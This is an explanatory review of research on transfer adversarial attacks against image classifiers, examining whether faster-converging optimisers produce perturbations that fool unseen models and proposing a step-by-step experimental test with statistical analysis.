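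The theorem is also weaker evidence against flatness than it may seem. It only sets an upper limit on the gap, so it cannot show that any flat example transfers badly. The proof also assumes that ‖δ‖² is small, but when pixel values are scaled to between 0 and 1, a perturbation that uses the full budget of ε = 16 on a 224 by 224 image has a ‖δ‖² of about 590.

A further step derives a minimum for the target's loss by subtracting the limit on the gap from the square of the surrogate's loss. This does not follow from the rest. If the surrogate's loss is 5 and the target's is 3, the squared gap is 4, but the target's squared loss is 3² = 9, which is less than 5² − 4 = 21. The limit does imply that the target's average loss is at least the surrogate's average loss minus the square root of the limit.

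In Fan and colleagues' experiments, the choice of objective affected transfer far more than additional convergence did. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate and ε = 16, TPA fooled a vision transformer on 93.5% of images, compared with 62.6% for RAP and 43.1% for MI-FGSM. The team ran every attack for 20 iterations to make sure it had converged, and report that this changed success by less than 1% compared with ten iterations.

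Zheng and colleagues proved a different bound in 2025, which treats surrogates and targets as samples from two populations of models. Their "risk" is the average loss from the attacker's point of view, so it is high when the attack fails:

target risk ≤ surrogate risk + sharpness + D/c₁ + c₂r + confidence term.

Sharpness is the most that the surrogate risk can increase within a set distance of the adversarial example. D is the discrepancy between the surrogate and target populations. In the simplest version of the bound, it is the largest difference between their average risks over all images whose surrogate risk is at most r. The constants c₁ and c₂ balance the terms, and the confidence term accounts for the limited number of surrogates.

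An optimiser can lower the surrogate risk and the sharpness, but the discrepancy D depends mainly on which surrogates the attacker has. Better optimisation can help a little by allowing a smaller r, which leaves fewer images on which the models can disagree. Zheng and colleagues use the bound to sort existing attacks. MI-FGSM and NI-FGSM target only the surrogate risk, while PGN and RAP also reduce sharpness. Random image transformations and additional surrogates are meant to reduce the discrepancy, which may be why attacks that use them can keep improving over long runs.

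The bound shows which factors matter, but it isn't useful for predicting success rates. Its confidence term has K − 1 in the denominator, where K is the number of surrogates, so the bound gives no guarantee with a single surrogate, which is what most comparisons of optimisers use. Even with 200 surrogates and an image of 224 by 224 pixels, the term is more than 11 if the neighbourhood's radius equals the budget, while the risk is always between 0 and 1. A larger radius shrinks the confidence term but increases the sharpness.

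### Watching both models during an attack

The decomposition predicts that in some runs the surrogate's loss should keep rising while the target's stalls. Liu, Guo and Gao (2026) show such a case in *Anchoring Adversarial Trajectories to Data Manifolds*. They plotted both losses for PGD, which raised the surrogate's loss quickly but soon stopped raising the loss on the target, Inception-v3. After that, the gap between the two losses grew as fast as the surrogate's loss.

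Liu and colleagues also compared how far an attack distorts the features inside each model. They measured distortion as 1 − cos(f_clean, f_adv), where f_clean and f_adv are a network's internal features for the original and the altered image. It is 0 if the features keep their direction and grows as they turn away. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate and two convolutional networks and two transformers as targets, the distortion that PGD caused in the surrogate was only weakly related to the distortion in the targets. Distortion also varied more between targets under PGD than under Liu and colleagues' own attack. They show this in a plot and don't report a correlation coefficient, so the evidence shows the direction of the difference but not its size.

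Their explanation is that raw gradients push the attack out of the small region of pixel space that natural images occupy. Different networks draw similar boundaries inside that region because they learned from similar images, but outside it each network's behaviour is largely arbitrary. To counter this, their method, MABT, filters the image before computing each gradient, by default shrinking it to 90% of its size and enlarging it again. It also runs three warm-up rounds to find a better starting perturbation, using slightly altered copies of the surrogate.

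The filter and the warm-up helped PGD about equally. Averaged over 12 targets, success rose from 15.2% to 20.2% with the filter alone, 20.0% with the warm-up alone and 28.6% with both. The filter needs no additional gradients, so its gain comes from changing the function that the attack maximises. The warm-up increases the gradients per run from 10 to 28, and it can move pixels up to 60% of the way to the edge of the budget before the main attack begins. Warming up for too long reduced transfer, which Liu and colleagues attribute to overfitting to the surrogate.

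Tests of other filters only partly support the geometric explanation. If filtering helps by keeping the image close to natural ones, the filters that best restore natural images should improve transfer most. Filtering with the image generator Stable Diffusion raised the success rate to 32.7%, above the 28.6% for resizing. But a network trained to remove noise reached only 21.3%, while reducing the number of brightness levels did as well as resizing. Resizing also resembles the image transformations in older attacks, so it may help for the same reason they do.

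## How could the claim be tested properly?

A proper test would compare many optimisers under the same conditions, measuring each optimiser's surrogate loss curve and transfer rate. Most papers publish only success rates, and correlations calculated from those are easy to misread.

### A correlation that changes sign

Lin and colleagues tested six attacks made on Inception-v3. Five appeared earlier, and the sixth, SI-NI-FGSM, is NI-FGSM averaged over scaled copies of the image. A rank correlation measures how closely two rankings of the attacks agree. It is +1 if the rankings are identical and −1 if they are reversed. In the table, rank 1 is the lowest success rate, and tied attacks each get the average of their ranks.

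| Attack | Inception-v3 (surrogate) | Rank | Inception-v4 | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 67.1% | 1 | 26.7% | 4 |
| PGD | 99.5% | 2 | 17.3% | 1 |
| I-FGSM | 99.9% | 3 | 20.7% | 3 |
| C&W | 100.0% | 5 | 18.4% | 2 |
| NI-FGSM | 100.0% | 5 | 52.6% | 5 |
| SI-NI-FGSM | 100.0% | 5 | 76.0% | 6 |

Over all six attacks, the rank correlation between white-box success and transfer is +0.4. Without the two Nesterov attacks, C&W is alone at the top of the white-box ranking with rank 4. The differences between the two ranks are then −3 for FGSM, 1 for PGD, 0 for I-FGSM and 2 for C&W. Their squares add up to 14, and the standard formula for n attacks without ties gives

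1 − 6 × 14 / (n(n² − 1)) = 1 − 84/60 = −0.4.

The correlation depends on which attacks are included. Dropping only FGSM raises it to +0.67, while dropping only SI-NI-FGSM, which maximises a different function from the rest, lowers it to +0.15.

Four attacks are too few to establish a relationship in either direction, because 18 of their 24 possible orders give a correlation of at least 0.4 or at most −0.4. The white-box ranks are also unreliable, because the order of three of the attacks depends on only six images out of 1,000. PGD failed on five, I-FGSM on one and C&W on none.

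White-box success is also a poor substitute for convergence speed, because it cannot separate attacks that all reach 100%. Three of these attacks do, including C&W, whose changes are only just large enough to fool the surrogate.

Comparing more attacks does not isolate the effect of convergence speed. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, the rank correlation between white-box success and transfer to Inception-v3 is −0.37 over 27 gradient-based attacks, and −0.51 without FGSM. Many of the attacks that transfer best average gradients over a neighbourhood, which slightly lowers their white-box success, so the negative correlation mostly reflects a difference in what the attacks maximise.

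The same benchmark also weakens the evidence from one of the three papers that Wang and colleagues cite for their statement about convergence. That paper introduced AI-FGTM, which uses Adam and replaces the sign function with a smoother one. AI-FGTM had an average success rate of 36.3% in the benchmark, lower than MI-FGSM's 38.3%.

### Perturbation size

If a faster optimiser also changes the image more, the larger change could explain its better transfer. *Transfer Attacks Revisited* (Mao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) tested nine attacks on commercial image-recognition services from Google, Amazon, Baidu and Alibaba. The misclassification rate correlated strongly with the perturbation's L2 norm (more than 0.8), but less with the largest change to any pixel (at most 0.41).

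They also tried perturbations that used no gradients. Each one moved every pixel value up or down at random by 25.5 levels, a tenth of the full scale. They drew new ones until one fooled the surrogate or they had made 1,000 attempts. The resulting images fooled Google's service 39.1% of the time and Amazon's 16.5% of the time, more often than many gradient-based attacks with the same limit on pixel changes. A large enough change can therefore cause many errors even if its direction is mostly random.

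Chen, Tao and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring the Transferability of ℓ∞ Attacks by the ℓ2 Norm*, came closest to a proper test of the claim. They ran seven optimisers on four surrogates, stopped each at the same surrogate loss and tested the resulting images on nine targets. They measured the size of the perturbations by root mean square error (RMSE), a typical change per pixel value, which cannot exceed 16 when ε = 16.

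At equal surrogate loss, adversarial examples made with Adam and two of its relatives had the largest perturbations and transferred best. Those made with momentum and Nesterov's method had the smallest perturbations and transferred worst, less well than those made with plain gradient steps. In a second experiment, Chen, Tao and colleagues added a reward for larger perturbations but stopped the optimisers at the same loss as before, and transfer rose in every case.

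Momentum therefore lost its usual advantage once the surrogate loss was equal. Perhaps it reached that loss early, before its perturbation had grown large. If so, momentum transfers better in a fixed number of steps because it makes more progress on the surrogate loss, which fits the claim about speed. The stopping point is unclear, though, because Chen, Tao and colleagues give it as a loss of 0.03, and a cross-entropy of 0.03 would mean the surrogate still gave the correct label a probability of 97%.

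When they stopped every attack at an RMSE of 15 instead, almost all the optimisers produced examples that transferred equally well. This suggests that the optimiser affects transfer only by changing the size of the perturbation. But an RMSE of 15 is so close to the maximum that an attack has to change nearly every pixel by almost as much as allowed, which may hide differences that exist at the usual RMSEs of about 7 for PGD and about 12 for the momentum and Nesterov attacks.

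In the AdaMI experiments by Tao and colleagues, attacks with a higher FID tended to transfer better. Across the 13 attacks in their main comparison, the rank correlation between FID and transfer to Inception-v3 is +0.88. However, FID is an imperfect measure of perturbation size. It usually compares features inside an Inception network, so a perturbation may raise the FID simply because it disrupts Inception-v3. This overlap cannot fully explain the correlation, which is just as high (+0.92) when the target is DenseNet-121.

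The size of the perturbation does not fully explain how well an attack transfers. *Towards Good Practices in Evaluating Transfer Adversarial Attacks* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reports image-quality scores from which the RMSE can be calculated. PGD had an RMSE of about 10.0 and fooled Inception-v3 on 43.6% of images, while an attack that randomly resizes and pads the image had an RMSE of about 10.2 and fooled it on 69.8%. NI-FGSM made smaller changes than MI-FGSM (an RMSE of about 12.7 against 14.6) but transferred better to all three ordinary targets.

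An optimiser that reverses fewer steps produces a larger perturbation, so faster convergence may improve transfer by increasing perturbation size. A test should therefore compare attacks without restricting size, to see whether speed predicts transfer at all, and at equal size, to see whether speed helps in any other way.

### Computation, tuning and the choice of targets

When Tao and colleagues timed the attacks, NCS took only about 14 times as long as MI-FGSM to compute 20 times as many gradients, probably because the processor computes several at once. NCS also uses 72% more memory. AdaMI computes as many gradients as MI-FGSM but takes 14% longer, so an equal-time comparison would allow MI-FGSM an eleventh step.

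Unequal computation can change which attack performs best. Attacks that transform the image are often compared using different numbers of transformed copies. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues gave five such attacks, including variance tuning, the same number of copies. The earliest, random resizing and padding, beat all the others.

Tuning gives new methods another advantage. Tao and colleagues chose AdaMI's averaging parameter through a search that took transfer into account, but kept the standard settings for the older attacks. If someone tried ten equally good settings on 1,000 images and kept the one with the best score, chance alone would make it look about 2.4 points better than average, assuming a success rate near 37% and independent errors. Testing every setting on the same images reduces this bias, but AdaMI's gain on Inception-v3 was only 1.6 points.

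The test should give each optimiser the same number of tuning attempts and choose the settings that raise the surrogate loss fastest, without using results from any target model. Giving every attack the same step size, as Wang and colleagues do, can still favour some optimisers. A step of 1.6 pixel levels may suit MI-FGSM but be far too short for an optimiser whose steps shrink.

The choice of target can reverse the ranking of two attacks. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues tested attacks against three purifiers. Against NRP, NI-FGSM succeeded on 83.3% of images and MI-FGSM on 49.4%. Against DiffPure, MI-FGSM was slightly ahead, with 21.4% to NI-FGSM's 20.0%.

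Attacks cannot be ranked on a target they barely affect. One adversarially trained network in the same study misclassified 22.2% of the clean images, and its error rate was 22.1% under PGD, 22.6% under MI-FGSM and 22.4% under NI-FGSM. An attack that used an adversarially trained surrogate raised the same network's error rate to 62.0%. A test on such targets therefore needs surrogates that produce a measurable effect, and it should use only images that every target classifies correctly.

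The choice of surrogate also affects transfer. Mao and colleagues compared four VGG networks of different depths. Misclassification was 7.8 points higher (standard error 1.3) with VGG-16 as the surrogate than with VGG-11, while VGG-13 and VGG-19 were no different from VGG-11. This 7.8-point difference is larger than many of the gains reported for new optimisers, so a result from one surrogate is weak evidence about optimisers in general.

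### What current guidelines cover

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues recommend comparing attacks only with others that work in a similar way. They also run the attacks long enough to see whether more iterations help. In their tests, transfer for MI-FGSM, NI-FGSM and PI-FGSM levelled off within ten iterations, and running up to 100 sometimes reduced it. They describe this levelling off as fast convergence, but their curves plot transfer success rather than surrogate loss. They also measure how visible each attack's changes are under a shared ε, but don't compare the attacks at equal RMSE.

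*BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023) puts 30 transfer attacks into one program built around I-FGSM. Each attack replaces only the part of the procedure it changes, which removes many accidental differences between implementations. On ImageNet, the benchmark uses five surrogates and 17 targets, three of them adversarially trained. Results varied little when evaluations were repeated on five random sets of 1,000 images.

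BlackboxBench shows that the best optimiser depends on the task. When each pixel had its own limit, PGN transferred best among the attacks that change the optimisation. When the limit applied to the L2 norm of the whole perturbation, variance tuning was best for untargeted attacks and NI-FGSM for targeted ones. The benchmark ranks attacks by their success averaged over all target models. This ranking helps in choosing an attack, but it doesn't show how fast each one raised the surrogate loss, and the average can hide a difference between ordinary and adversarially trained models.

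Wang and colleagues recommend saving adversarial examples as ordinary image files before testing them, because these files store pixel values as whole numbers and an attack with steps of 1.6 produces fractions. They also recommend using the latest published weights for ResNet models, which are more robust than the older ones. Following both recommendations would make results easier to compare, but neither addresses convergence.

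### A test, step by step

The following experiment would use methods that already exist.

1. Choose about 30 optimisers that all maximise the same cross-entropy loss on the untransformed image. They should include I-FGSM, MI-FGSM, NI-FGSM, Adam, AdaMI and ordinary gradient ascent. Some could be versions of one attack with different settings, such as MI-FGSM with μ between 0 and 1.
2. Tune each optimiser on a separate set of images, using only the surrogate loss. Then fix its step-size rule, rather than tying it to the planned number of steps, and start every run from the clean image.
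3. Save the image after every gradient evaluation, up to 100 or more. Record its surrogate loss, its L2 norm and whether it fools each target.
4. Compare the optimisers at equal numbers of gradient evaluations, such as 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100.
5. Compare them again at equal surrogate loss, using the first image in each run that reaches a loss of 5, for example. At that loss, the surrogate gives the correct label a probability of 0.7%.
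6. Compare them a third time at equal perturbation norm. Shrinking the larger perturbations keeps their direction and never takes them outside the box. A perturbation with an RMSE of 12 would match one with an RMSE of 7 after multiplication by 0.58. The surrogate loss has to be measured again afterwards.
7. Repeat everything with several surrogates, including adversarially trained ones, and report the results for ordinary and adversarially trained targets separately.

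Speed needs a definition separate from the final loss, such as the average surrogate loss over the first ten gradient evaluations. Suppose optimiser A has losses of 2, 5, 8, 9 and 10 after 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 gradients, and optimiser B has losses of 1, 3, 6, 9 and 11. Averaged over these five points, A has 6.8 and B has 6.0, so A is faster by this measure, although B ends with a higher loss. Using both measures would show whether transfer follows early progress or final loss. Running the slower optimisers for longer, like the control in the diffusion-model experiment, would show whether a fast optimiser's advantage lasts when the others have more time to converge.

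Each comparison should also include random perturbations of the same size. One way to make them is to keep the size of every pixel's change but choose its sign at random. If the resulting images fool a target almost as often as the attack does, the attack's success comes from general damage to the image rather than from the optimiser's use of the surrogate.

For each pair of surrogate and target, the experimenter would then calculate the rank correlation between speed and transfer. With 30 optimisers, an observed correlation of +0.5 would have a 95% confidence interval of roughly +0.16 to +0.73. Results from different pairs of networks are not independent, because they share optimisers, images and often architectures. The experimenter can allow for this by repeatedly resampling images, networks and whole families of optimisers and recalculating the correlation.

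Using the same images for every optimiser makes small differences easier to detect. Suppose that, out of 1,000 images, 60 fool the target only under attack A and 44 only under attack B. A's success rate is then 1.6 percentage points higher, with a standard error of 1.0. If each attack had instead used a separate set of 1,000 images and succeeded on about 37% of them, the standard error would be about 2.2.

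A regression could separate the factors further by predicting transfer from convergence speed, RMSE, surrogate and target. It would show how much speed improves the prediction once the other factors are known. The analysis could be modelled on that of Mao and colleagues, who estimate the effects of the attack, the surrogate and the target service together and give a standard error for each.

### Which results would support or refute it?

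If the claim is true, convergence speed and transfer should be positively correlated at equal numbers of gradient evaluations, for most surrogates and targets. The other two comparisons would help explain the result.

| Result | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| Positive at equal gradients and at equal norm | Speed predicts transfer, and not only through larger perturbations |
| Positive at equal gradients, near zero at equal norm | Speed predicts transfer because faster optimisers change the image more |
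| Positive at equal gradients, near zero at equal surrogate loss | Faster optimisers transfer better because they reach a higher loss |
| Positive only for ordinary targets | The claim holds only when the target resembles the surrogate |
| Near zero at equal gradients, with a narrow interval | Speed does not predict transfer |
| Negative at equal gradients | Faster optimisers overfit sooner, or transfer worse for another reason |

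Refuting the claim takes more data than supporting it. With 30 optimisers, an observed correlation of zero would have a 95% confidence interval of about −0.36 to +0.36, which still includes a modest positive relationship. Ruling out a correlation of +0.3 would take about 45 optimisers, even if the observed correlation were zero.

The answer may also depend on when the attacks stop. Suppose transfer rises until the surrogate loss reaches 8 and then falls, whichever optimiser is used. Faster optimisers would be closer to the peak after five gradients and transfer better, which would support the claim, but after 50 they would be further past it and transfer worse, which would refute it. The test should therefore report the correlation between convergence speed and transfer at every stopping point, and count the claim as supported only at those where the correlation is positive.
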